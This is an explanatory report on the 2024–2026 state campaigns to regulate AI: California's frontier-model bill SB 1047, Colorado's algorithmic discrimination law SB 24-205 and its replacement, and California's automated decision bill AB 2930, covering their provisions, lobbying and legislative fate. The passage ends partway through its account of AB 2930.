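# California's SB 1047 and Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law: two state campaigns to regulate AI, 2024–2026

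## Two kinds of state AI bill in 2024

The California and Colorado legislatures both passed bills to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in 2024. California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have required the companies that build the most powerful AI models to guard against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 (SB 24-205) dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, but the legislature postponed its start and then replaced it in May 2026, before any company had to comply. A California bill with much the same aim as Colorado's, Assembly Bill 2930 (AB 2930), never reached a final vote.

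A *frontier bill*, such as SB 1047, regulates the developers of the most powerful AI models to prevent catastrophes. A *decision bill*, such as SB 24-205 or AB 2930, regulates AI used in decisions about individuals, to prevent discrimination or to give those individuals rights.

### Why the states acted

In 2024 the United States had no general federal statute on AI. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in 2022, set out five principles without legal force. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on their largest training runs, but President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

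*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, described the states as filling "a perceived vacuum of congressional inaction". They had already done so on privacy, where more than a dozen states had passed broad laws since 2018, many with rules on automated decisions. State Senator Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote SB 1047, told critics that he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own.

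The state drafters borrowed much from the federal documents. They adapted SB 1047's measure of a powerful model from Biden's order. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for its July hearing, *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), describes AB 2930 as an attempt to put many of the Blueprint's principles into law.

### Catastrophes and decisions

Frontier bills are meant to address disasters that a general-purpose AI model could help cause. For example, an attacker who wants to black out a city but lacks the skill might ask a model to find flaws in the software that controls the power grid and to write code that exploits them. Hospitals would lose power and people would die. SB 1047 called such an event a *critical harm*, which included a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

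*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a June 2024 staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The committee thought it possible but unlikely that OpenAI's GPT-4 could cause a critical harm.

Supporters of decision bills could point to problems that had already happened. The Senate committee quoted a 2018 Reuters report on an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon. A team there had been building programs since 2014 to read résumés and give each applicant one to five stars. By 2015 the company realised that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men.

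A hiring choice is one kind of *consequential decision*, a decision with a major effect on a person's access to work, housing, credit, education, health care or similar goods. Decision bills impose duties on the use of AI in these decisions, whatever the size of the system. They can cover a small statistical model that scores rental applicants, but not a far more powerful chatbot that only writes poems. Frontier bills impose duties based on how powerful a model is, before anyone knows what its users will do with it.

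### Who is a developer, and how large is a large model

Both kinds of bill put duties on a *developer*, but they define the term differently. Suppose one company trains a large general-purpose model, a software firm adapts it to rank résumés, and a hospital uses the firm's product to hire nurses. Under AB 2930, the software firm would be the developer because it substantially modified an AI system to make consequential decisions. The hospital would be the *deployer*, the party that uses the system to make decisions about people. The company that trained the original model would probably have no duties. Under SB 1047, that company would be the developer if its model was large enough. The hospital would have no duties, and the software firm would have them only if it had retrained the model on an enormous scale.

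"Large enough" referred mainly to *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while a model learns from its data. SB 1047 defined a *covered model* as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. The bill also had rules for computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that rate would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, a little under twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so the training would take longer.

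The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time were at roughly a tenth of the threshold. The European Union's AI Act set a comparable threshold at 10²⁵.

Compute appeals to drafters because a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. But it is only a proxy for danger. The committee thought that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations might one day prove capable of critical harm, and that models at 10²⁶ might turn out to be harmless, in which case the state would waste its effort on them.

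### Intentional discrimination and disparate impact

US law recognises two forms of discrimination, and most arguments over decision bills depend on the difference. *Disparate treatment* is intentional, as when an employer turns down an applicant because she is a woman. *Disparate impact* requires no intent. It occurs, for example, when an employer applies the same rule to everyone, the rule screens out one group far more often than another, and the employer cannot justify the rule.

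The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact as a ground for liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for the better jobs at a North Carolina power plant. Those requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that the tests or the diploma were related to job performance. In 2015 the Court confirmed that the federal Fair Housing Act also covers disparate impact.

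An employment case of this kind has up to three steps. The claimant first has to show a gap in outcomes, though many such gaps turn out to be lawful. If a screening tool advances 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, for example, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, well under the 80% that federal agencies adopted as a rule of thumb in 1978. The employer can then defend the tool by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying another method that would meet the employer's needs with a smaller gap and that the employer refused to adopt.

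The second form of discrimination is especially important with software. The recruiting tool could disfavour women even if nobody at Amazon wanted it to. Deleting each applicant's sex from the data may not fix the problem, because other details, such as the name of a women's college, carry the same information. The Senate committee's other example is closer to intentional discrimination. Federal housing officials charged that Meta had used algorithms that relied partly on race, national origin and sex to choose who saw housing advertisements, and Meta settled.

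The two decision bills covered both forms. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines *algorithmic discrimination* as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of a protected trait. AB 2930 had similar wording by the summer of 2024. Earlier drafts had referred to "unjustified" treatment or impacts, but its author switched to "unlawful" after businesses complained that the older word was unclear. The switch probably also narrowed the bill, since "unjustified" could have covered disparities that no existing law forbids. The new wording ties the bill's duties to existing discrimination law, including the employer's defences.

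### Where a bill can shrink or die

A California bill starts in one house, where it goes through policy committees, a fiscal committee if it would cost the state money, and a vote of the full house. The other house then repeats the process. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes before the bill goes to the governor. This process gives legislators many chances to amend a bill. Plural Policy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists ten amended versions of SB 1047, and its *Automated decision systems* (2024) lists eight of AB 2930.

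In June 2024 the Assembly privacy committee strengthened SB 1047 by adding outside audits and striking out an exemption. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also wrote AB 2930. Kohler recounts that by the end of August other amendments had removed a planned regulatory division and replaced the original standard of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which means what a prudent party would do to avoid causing harm.

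In California, any bill estimated to cost $50,000 or more must also clear the *suspense file*, a holding list kept by the appropriations committee of each house. The committees announce which bills may proceed twice a year, in May and August. CalMatters (2025), a news organisation that covers state government, watched the Assembly committee send 82 bills to the file in under two minutes. In the summer of 2024, the two committees blocked about a third of the 830 bills on their lists.

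Legislators rarely kill a bill by voting against it in public. CalMatters found that only 25 of the 2,403 bills that died in the 2023–2024 session, about 1%, were defeated by a majority of "no" votes. Assemblymember Corey Jackson, who lost a child tax credit bill on the suspense file, called the process corrupt. Lorena Gonzalez, a former chair of the Assembly committee, thought it unfair to call it secretive, because anyone can read the cost estimates and comment on them. The estimates are public, but the committees' reasons for holding or amending a particular bill often stay private, which limits what anyone can say about their decisions on the AI bills. SB 1047 and AB 2930 each went onto the file twice, and both came off it with amendments on May 16 and August 15, 2024.

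A bill can also stall just before a final vote. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines the *inactive file* as the set of bills that are ready for the floor but dormant. A bill's author can bring it back later if the session has time left. AB 2930 went to the inactive file at Senator Thomas Umberg's request on August 31, 2024, and died there because that was the last day of the session's ordinary business. Bauer-Kahan's next attempt, AB 1018, went to the inactive file at Wiener's request on September 13, 2025 (BillTrack50, 2025), but it could return in 2026 because 2025 was the first year of a two-year session. A senator's request does not necessarily mean opposition, since an Assembly bill needs a senator to manage it on the Senate floor.

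Overriding a veto in California requires a two-thirds vote in each house, which means 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 1047's last votes were 30–9 in the Senate, enough for an override, and 48–16 in the Assembly, six votes short.

Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205 four weeks after its introduction, while SB 1047 took almost seven months. Most of the struggle over the Colorado law came after the governor signed it. Its main duties were set to begin on February 1, 2026, more than twenty months after signing (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), which gave companies time to prepare and opponents time to fight it again.

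In spring 2025 Senator Robert Rodriguez, the main Senate sponsor of Colorado's law, introduced a bill to amend it. A week later he moved to postpone that bill indefinitely, which is how a Colorado committee kills a bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025). In August another committee killed a proposal to repeal the law, according to the General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-008* (2025). The legislature instead passed an act that only delayed the law until June 30, 2026, according to Plural Policy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025).

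On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of SB 24-205, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Less than three weeks later, Polis signed the replacement. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes it as an act that "repeals and reenacts" the 2024 provisions, meaning that the legislature deleted the old text and put new requirements in its place. SB 24-205 had been law for almost two years, but its main duties never took effect.

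### Timeline, February 2024 to January 2027

The timeline also includes SB 53, the narrower frontier AI law that California passed a year after the veto. The dates for SB 53 come from the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

- February 7, 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047 in the California Senate.
- February 15, 2024: Bauer-Kahan introduces AB 2930 in the California Assembly.
- April 10, 2024: Rodriguez introduces SB 24-205 in the Colorado Senate.
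- May 8, 2024: Colorado's legislature gives SB 24-205 its final approval.
- May 17, 2024: Polis signs SB 24-205.
- May 21, 2024: SB 1047 passes the California Senate, 32–1, and AB 2930 passes the Assembly, 50–14.
- August 15, 2024: Both California bills leave the suspense file for the second time, with amendments.
- August 28, 2024: SB 1047 passes the Assembly, 48–16.
- August 29, 2024: The California Senate accepts the Assembly's changes to SB 1047, 30–9.
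- August 31, 2024: AB 2930 goes to the inactive file and dies.
- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- May 5, 2025: A Colorado Senate committee kills Rodriguez's bill to amend SB 24-205.
- August 21, 2025: Another Colorado Senate committee kills a bill to repeal SB 24-205.
- August 28, 2025: Polis signs the delay of SB 24-205 to June 30, 2026.
- September 13, 2025: AB 1018, the successor to AB 2930, goes to the inactive file.
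- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- January 1, 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- April 27, 2026: A federal court blocks enforcement of SB 24-205.
- May 14, 2026: Polis signs SB 26-189, which replaces SB 24-205.
- January 1, 2027: The duties in SB 26-189 are due to start, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI delays them, a possibility that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) raised in May 2026.

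## Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law of 2024

### A bill shared with Connecticut

SB 24-205 began as one of a pair of bills, the other in Connecticut. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, wanted legislators in different states to agree on an approach to AI before writing their own laws. He described the plan to a reporter in May 2023, and more than 60 lawmakers joined at first, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank that gets over 90% of its funding from the private sector, organised the meetings. Maroney chaired the steering committee, which included Robert Rodriguez of Colorado. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) described itself as a neutral convenor and said that lawmakers set the agenda. It withdrew in February 2025 after attacks from opponents of state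 AI laws.

Maroney and Rodriguez had sponsored their states' privacy laws and were now working on identical AI bills. Connecticut's version, Senate Bill 2, moved first. Rodriguez introduced his on April 10, 2024, and rewrote much of it two weeks later to match changes to Connecticut's bill. Sixteen business and technology groups later complained, in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), that people in Colorado had to read Connecticut's amendments to learn what would happen to their own bill a week or two later.

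Connecticut's Senate passed its bill 24–12 on April 24, with every Republican opposed. The bill would have required developers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination from July 2025 and penalised some deepfake videos of real people. According to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024), Microsoft and IBM supported the bill, Google had moved from opposed to neutral, and the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group of more than 1,000 companies, opposed it. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, thought the bill premature and feared that it would drive technology companies away. He told an interviewer that no state should do this alone and that the states should act "as a collective". Maroney's group was trying to organise such collective action, though one state still had to act first.

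After the Senate vote, the speaker of Connecticut's House was open to holding a vote unless Governor Lamont explicitly threatened a veto. On May 7, the day before the session ended, Lamont did, and the bill died, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov’s veto threat*. Colorado's House gave its version preliminary approval that night. Rodriguez went ahead with the bill, although it would make Colorado the only state with such a law and Polis's administration had asked for a task force to study the subject instead.

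### How much of the text came from Workday

Workday sells software for human resources and finance, and more than half of the Fortune 500 use it. Some of its products help employers screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the company after he was rejected for more than 100 jobs he had applied for through its software. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability, which Workday denies.

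Workday also wrote a model AI bill and circulated it among state legislators. A reporter who obtained the confidential draft found close matches in bills from six states, including California and Connecticut, according to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. Key language in the Connecticut bill matched the draft nearly word for word. Maroney said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the draft. One of those executives presented the company's proposals to his multistate group on March 1, 2024.

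Critics objected most to the phrase "controlling factor" in Workday's draft. The rules applied only to tools built, sold or modified to be the controlling factor in a consequential decision. An employer could argue that its software was exempt because a human recruiter always makes the final choice, and the draft required no independent audit that might disprove this. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said the loophole nullified the whole law. Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed person uses its output and remains accountable.

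Colorado's bill dropped that phrase. By April 24, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L.001* (2024), it covered any system that was a "substantial factor", meaning one that assists in a decision and can alter the outcome. This includes a system that produces a ranked list for a recruiter to read before choosing whom to call.

Colorado's law did keep two other features of the Workday draft. Companies would assess their own systems, and people harmed by a violation could not sue under the new law. These features are weaker evidence of Workday's influence because Rodriguez's 2021 privacy act already worked in much the same way.

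When Polis signed the bill, Scherer told The Colorado Sun that the text could essentially be traced back to a model bill from an HR technology company. Workday said it had talked to lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. Both statements can be true if the text reached Colorado through Connecticut's bill. Rodriguez acknowledged Connecticut's influence, and *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) of the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the Connecticut bill as the model for Colorado's law. The register of lobbyists on SB 24-205 lists nobody working for Workday, although a company can also act through a trade association.

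Maroney was annoyed by the charge that he was peddling bills written by industry, and pointed out in an Associated Press story carried by CJME that the Consumer Technology Association had bought advertisements and built a website to fight his bill. This is good evidence that the industry was divided, but it does not rule out Workday's influence. A large vendor that expects regulation anyway may prefer one familiar text in every state, while companies that have never dealt with such rules would rather have none. The Communications Workers of America, a union, remained unconvinced, and its *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026) still lists "The 'Workday Bills'" under bad legislation.

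### Which systems were high-risk

The 2024 act put most of its duties on developers and deployers of a *high-risk AI system*, one that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making it. The decision had to have a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident could get something in one of eight areas, or on its cost or terms:

- education
- employment
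- financial or lending services
- essential government services
- health care
- housing
- insurance
- legal services

Because the law covers decisions about cost and terms, a landlord's software could fall under it by setting a higher deposit for some tenants, even if it rejected no one.

The final text defined a substantial factor as something an AI system generates that assists in the decision and could change its outcome. This included any prediction or recommendation about a person that someone used as a basis for the decision. For example, an AI-generated credit score that a loan officer reads before approving a mortgage would qualify, but a program that corrects the spelling in the approval letter would not.

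The act excluded systems meant for a "narrow procedural task" and systems that look for patterns in past human decisions without replacing or influencing them. It also listed ordinary technologies that were not high-risk, including calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters, video games and antivirus software. The list changed very little, because a listed technology lost its exemption if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, and the same test applied to every other system. Rice and colleagues suggest that Rodriguez probably included the list for clarity and to win support, after complaints that a California agency's draft rules covered too much.

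SB 24-205 applied to anyone doing business in Colorado who built or used a high-risk system, regardless of size, though it eased some requirements for small deployers. State privacy laws, by contrast, usually apply only to companies above some level of revenue or data.

One duty also applied to ordinary AI systems. A company that offered a system meant to interact with consumers, such as a customer service chatbot, had to tell them they were dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person.

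### What developers had to document

A developer had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination in the intended and contracted uses of its system. Most of the specific duties were about passing information to the customer. A company selling software that ranks résumés would have had to give each employer:

- a statement of the software's foreseeable uses, and of uses known to be harmful or inappropriate;
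- a summary of the kinds of data used in training, and the software's known limitations, including risks of discrimination;
- an account of how the company tested the software before selling it, how it checked its data for bias and what it did to reduce the risks;
- instructions on how people should use and monitor the software;
- whatever else the employer needed for its own impact assessment.

The developer also had to summarize on its website the types of high-risk system it sold and how it managed the risk of discrimination. It did not have to publish the detailed documents or reveal trade secrets, but the attorney general could require it to hand over the documents within ninety days.

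An employer could become a developer. The definition covered anyone whose deliberate change to an AI system created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. Retraining a purchased tool on ten years of the employer's own hiring records could well have met that test.

Developers complained most about a reporting duty. A developer had ninety days to tell the attorney general and every known deployer if its own testing showed that a system in use had probably caused algorithmic discrimination, or if a deployer sent it a credible report of it. Rice and colleagues found that this duty went further than Connecticut's bill. Companies argued that they could not see what their customers did with the software. It is also hard to tell from one complaint whether a system treated one person badly or disadvantages a whole group, and the act gave little guidance on when to report a single case.

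### What deployers had to assess and disclose

Deployers owed the same reasonable care. Most also had to run a risk-management programme, judged against a recognised standard such as the federal framework of 2023. They had to complete an impact assessment every year and within ninety days of any substantial modification, and review each system annually to make sure it was not causing algorithmic discrimination. They also had to publish a statement on their websites about the high-risk systems they used, how they managed the risks, and what information they collected.

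The impact assessment had to cover the system's purpose and benefits, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, the system's inputs and outputs, how its performance was measured, and how it was monitored after launch. The deployer had to keep the records for at least three years after it last used the system. If a deployer discovered that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination, it too had ninety days to notify the attorney general.

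The act let each deployer choose and document its own method of testing for discrimination. By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144, an earlier rule on hiring software, requires specific audits, though critics say some of its measures are inappropriate or undeveloped. According to Rice and colleagues, civil society groups thought Colorado's approach gave companies too much room to declare their own systems fair.

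The word "unlawful" in the definition of algorithmic discrimination gave companies further discretion over what to report. An employer that found its software advancing far fewer women than men could conclude that the software was job-related, that the gap was therefore lawful, and that there was nothing to report. The attorney general might disagree, but would have to learn of the gap some other way.

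### What a rejected applicant could do

Suppose a Denver delivery company with 300 employees buys software to score applicants for a supervisor's job. Maria, who is 58 and lives in Colorado, applies. The software gives her a low score because a background database shows four years without work. The recruiter opens only the twenty highest-scoring files, and the company rejects her.

Before the decision, the company would have had to tell Maria that it was using a high-risk AI system, why, and what decision was being made. It would also have had to give her a plain-language description of the software, a contact address and directions to its public statement. Where Colorado's privacy act gave people the right to opt out of certain automated profiling, the company would have had to mention that too, but the act does not cover job applicants like Maria.

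After rejecting Maria, the company would have to give her its principal reasons, including how and how much the software contributed to the decision, what type of data it processed and where the data came from. Maria could then see that the software had used her employment history from an outside database.

If Maria worked throughout those four years and the database is wrong, the company would have to give her an opportunity to correct the record. The act did not expressly require the company to run the software again.

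**Appeal.** The person affected could appeal the decision, and the appeal would have to allow human review if technically feasible. The company could refuse an appeal only if it was not in the person's best interest, such as when a delay might endanger someone's life. That exception makes sense in a hospital but would rarely matter in hiring. The act set no deadline for the company to answer an appeal.

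Maria did not have to suspect discrimination to appeal. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, objected that people would appeal a decision "simply because it was adverse". Those appeals could be expensive for an employer with thousands of applicants. But an applicant who sees only her own file cannot prove discrimination at the start, so a right to appeal only in cases of proven discrimination would have been of little use to her.

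If Maria thought the software disadvantaged older people in general, the act would have helped her much less. The notice covered only her own case, not how the software scored other applicants over 50. The company's impact assessment might contain a comparison by age, but the company did not have to show it to her. Even if the attorney general obtained the assessment, the state's open records law would not make it public. She could complain to the attorney general, who alone could enforce the act, or sue under the older employment discrimination laws, which SB 24-205 left intact. The statement of reasons could have helped her lawyer in such a suit.

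A deployer with fewer than fifty full-time employees could skip the risk programme, the impact assessment and the website statement if it met three conditions. It could not train the system on its own data, it had to use the system only as the developer intended, and it had to pass on to consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied. It still had to notify consumers, give reasons for adverse decisions, and let consumers correct their data and appeal.

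### Exemptions

Several industries obtained their own provisions. The act treated insurers as compliant if they were subject to Colorado's existing insurance law on algorithms and outside data. Banks and credit unions were compliant if their regulators examined them under rules on high-risk AI that were at least as strict as the act's and required regular audits for discrimination. Systems approved by a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration were exempt. Much work for the federal government was also exempt, unless the system helped to decide on jobs or housing.

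The act exempted health care providers covered by federal privacy law for AI recommendations that took effect only if a provider acted on them, as long as the recommendations were "not considered to be high risk". This condition was close to circular, since most of the act applied only to high-risk systems.

The definition of algorithmic discrimination also had two exceptions. A company could test its own system for discrimination, or use it solely to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity. A company that relied on one of the act's industry or federal exemptions had to prove that it qualified.

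### Supporters and opponents

The bill had little unconditional support outside the legislature. At its first hearing, before the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 24, a group of students spoke in favour of the bill, but every other witness asked the senators to amend or kill it, according to The Sum & Substance's *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill*. The committee advanced it 3–2 on party lines.

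Founders of local AI companies made some of the angriest objections. Logan Cerkovnik of Thumper.AI called the bill a de facto ban on releasing open-source models, whose files anyone can download and modify. Jon Nordmark of Iterate.AI expected to lay off software developers to hire lawyers. The committee's version was broader than the act Polis signed. It would have required developers of general-purpose models to document their training and testing, and developers of image and video generators to mark the output as synthetic. Rodriguez dropped both requirements before final passage, which focused the act more on decisions made with AI and probably addressed part of the founders' complaint. The Rocky Mountain AI Interest Group, with over 1,400 members, remained opposed.

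Labour unions opposed the bill as too weak. Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, told the Senate committee that it relied on companies to report themselves and used definitions too open-ended to enforce. She called self-regulation in the name of innovation "a cloak with a dagger hidden in it". She opposed the bill again at the House hearing on May 4, as did a witness for the Alphabet Workers Union, whose members work for Google's parent company. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado asked for amendments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024), which includes the hearing record, lists one witness in support. The committee advanced the bill 7–4.

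The lobbying entries in the Colorado General Assembly's bill history list Consumer Reports, the product-testing and advocacy organisation, as the only client supporting the bill. Microsoft, Google and Salesforce sought amendments, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The AFL-CIO opposed the bill on April 12, sought amendments on May 4 and was only monitoring it by May 6. The Teamsters local and the teachers' federation also stopped opposing it outright in the last days. The entries do not include the unions' reasons, so it is unclear whether the amendments satisfied them or they expected the bill to pass anyway.

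The state government was also divided. A manager from the governor's technology office wanted a task force and warned that fixed rules would soon be outdated. The attorney general's office worried that the bill had too few guardrails, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

The bill passed the House 41–22, with about six Democrats and most Republicans voting no. It passed the Senate 28–7, with one Democrat and six Republicans opposed. Representative Brianna Titone, who carried the bill in the House with Manny Rutinel, argued that an algorithm could already decide whether people were hired or fired and what they paid for insurance, as Connecticut Public's *In writing the country’s most sweeping AI law, Colorado focused on fairness* (2024) reports.

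The business groups then turned to the governor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked him to veto the bill, arguing that nobody had first studied which harms existing law failed to cover. This was a fair criticism of a bill that passed in four weeks. The sponsors answered that the main duties would not start until February 2026, and that the attorney general could use the time to write detailed rules. Some business groups thought those rulemaking powers created further uncertainty.

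Scherer disliked the signed law's weak enforcement, small-business exemption and protection for trade secrets, but thought it was as good as he could have hoped for given its origins. Workday's head of public policy, Chandler Morse, congratulated Governor Polis and called the law "a critical first step" that other states should follow. The company agreed with Polis that the law needed improvement before it took effect.

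### The governor's signing letter

Polis had founded internet companies before he entered politics, and some people at the Capitol expected a veto. He signed the bill on May 17, 2024, "with reservations", which he explained in a letter to the legislature. He feared that the law's "complex compliance regime" would harm an industry important to Colorado, and that different rules in every state would hold back innovation and competition. He wanted Congress to act instead, and he asked the legislature to amend the law before 2026 if Congress did not.

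He also objected to the law regulating the results of using AI "regardless of intent", writing that anti-discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct. He encouraged legislators to reexamine this approach, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024).

This was wrong as a description of US law on jobs and housing, where disparate impact was already a ground for liability. Rice and colleagues note that federal regulators, data scientists and civil rights advocates consider disparate impact a necessary part of preventing discrimination by AI, and suggest that the word "unlawful" in Colorado's definition may be a sign that Rodriguez did not mean to expand civil rights law. An intent requirement would have excluded cases like Amazon's recruiting tool.

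The act required companies to take reasonable care but did not make them liable for every bad result. Rice and colleagues expected enforcers to ask whether a company's precautions were proportionate to the risk. A deployer that tested its software properly and still produced an unlawful disparity might have broken the older discrimination laws without breaking this one.

Polis had a stronger case about compliance. Under the older laws, an employer mostly has to defend its hiring methods after someone complains. SB 24-205 would have made it examine its software every year, keep records and report its own violations, even if no applicant objected. Whether that is worth the cost depends on how often such reviews would find problems that a lawsuit would not, and neither side had evidence on this in 2024.

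### The letter of June 13, 2024

Pressure for changes continued after the signing. The sixteen groups that wrote to Polis on May 24 welcomed his doubts, repeated that most of their concerns had not been addressed and warned that Colorado was now an outlier. Legislators had passed a separate bill that enlarged an existing task force to study AI and bias, with places for an expert in generative AI and an advocate for people who had experienced discrimination by AI.

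Polis did not wait for it to report. On June 13, less than four weeks after the signing, he published an open letter with Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez himself. They wrote that local businesses feared prohibitive costs from the broad definition of AI and the disclosure duties, and they promised to work on five revisions:

1. Narrow the definition of AI systems to the most high-risk ones, in line with federal measures and with other states that have large technology sectors.
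2. Focus the rules on developers of high-risk systems, and not on smaller companies that use AI inside ordinary third-party software.
3. Replace the duty to disclose in advance with traditional enforcement, in which the attorney general investigates after the fact.
4. Make clear that the consumer's right of appeal means a right to take a complaint to the attorney general.
5. Consider other ways to make Colorado welcoming to innovation, especially by early-stage companies, while preventing discrimination.

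The third and fourth revisions would have removed much of what the act gave Maria. Without disclosure in advance, she might never learn that software had scored her. The act plainly let her appeal the company's decision, with human review where feasible, although the letter presented the fourth revision as a clarification. A complaint to the attorney general might lead to an investigation, but it would not get a recruiter to review her application.

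The second revision would move duties from deployers to developers, who had said all spring that they could not see how customers used their products. The change would spare many small employers, but employers, not developers, usually know who applied and who was hired.

Weiser's signature was a little surprising, since his office had wanted a stronger bill. Rodriguez had told the Senate in early May that the bill was already narrower than he wanted, and he was now offering to narrow it again. All three signatories also wrote that they were open to delaying the law so it could match rules in other states, and the legislature delayed it in 2025.

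## California's automated decision bill, AB 2930

AB 2930, a California bill with much the same aim as Colorado's new law, had already passed one house of the legislature when Colorado's leaders promised in June 2024 to narrow their law. It was the second such bill from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from the San Francisco Bay Area.

### The 2023 bill, AB 331

Bauer-Kahan's first bill, AB 331, would have required impact assessments and banned deployers from using tools that discriminated. It also included a *private right of action*, so a rejected applicant could have sued the deployer without waiting for a public official to act. Companies would have had to send every assessment to the state's Civil Rights Department within 60 days of completing it. The bill passed two policy committees in 2023 before the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it on the suspense file.

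AB 2930 dropped the right to sue and would require companies to hand over an assessment only if the department asked, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2024). The Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces Bill to Eliminate Bias in AI Decision-making* (2024) listed Microsoft and Workday as supporters on the day she introduced the bill.

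These concessions did not win over the trade associations. In 2023 SIIA, which represents software companies, had published a letter arguing that bias exists whether a decision is made by a human or is "a biproduct" of new technology. A business coalition repeated the sentence almost word for word, including the misspelling, in a letter dated April 9, 2024 (CCIA, *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools*, 2024).

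Like AB 331, the introduced bill covered only tools that were a "controlling factor" in a decision. Workday's model bill used the same phrase, which critics called a loophole. Amendments in April changed it to "substantial factor", which meant much the same as in Colorado's act.

### What the bill required, and where it went further than Colorado's law

The bill still had its full scope on July 3, 2024. *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (Mahoney, 2024) summarised that version for the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law. The bill covered most of the areas in Colorado's act, such as jobs, housing, credit and health care, and added several others, including bail, sentencing and parole, electricity and water, adoption and child protection, private arbitration, and voting. It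 also applied to state and local agencies. State agencies would have had until 2031 to comply fully.

**Impact assessments.** Colorado required impact assessments only from deployers, but AB 2930 also required developers to write one before offering a tool to customers and every year afterwards. A deployer's assessment had to explain which personal characteristics the tool measured, how it measured them and why they were relevant to the decision. It also had to consider whether a less discriminatory method was available. That question usually comes last in a disparate impact lawsuit, but AB 2930 would have made the deployer answer it in writing before anyone complained.

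A deployer would not have had to assess a tool before using it if it used the tool as the developer intended, made no substantial changes, and had the developer's assessment and documents. An employer that bought ordinary résumé-screening software would often have qualified for this exemption. Only the developer would then have assessed the software before the employer first used it, and the developer would not have known who would apply there.

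Under AB 2930, if an assessment identified a "reasonable risk" of algorithmic discrimination, the deployer could not use the tool until it had mitigated the risk. A developer could not offer the tool to customers if the risk was likely to arise under conditions in California. Colorado's act required reasonable care and a report to the attorney general but did not expressly order a company to stop using a tool.

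However, the ban depended on the company's own assessment, and the bill did not say how large a risk was "reasonable" or how far a company had to reduce it. A less careful assessment would have been less likely to trigger the ban. Until June, the bill had prohibited tools that "result in" algorithmic discrimination, whatever the assessment found.

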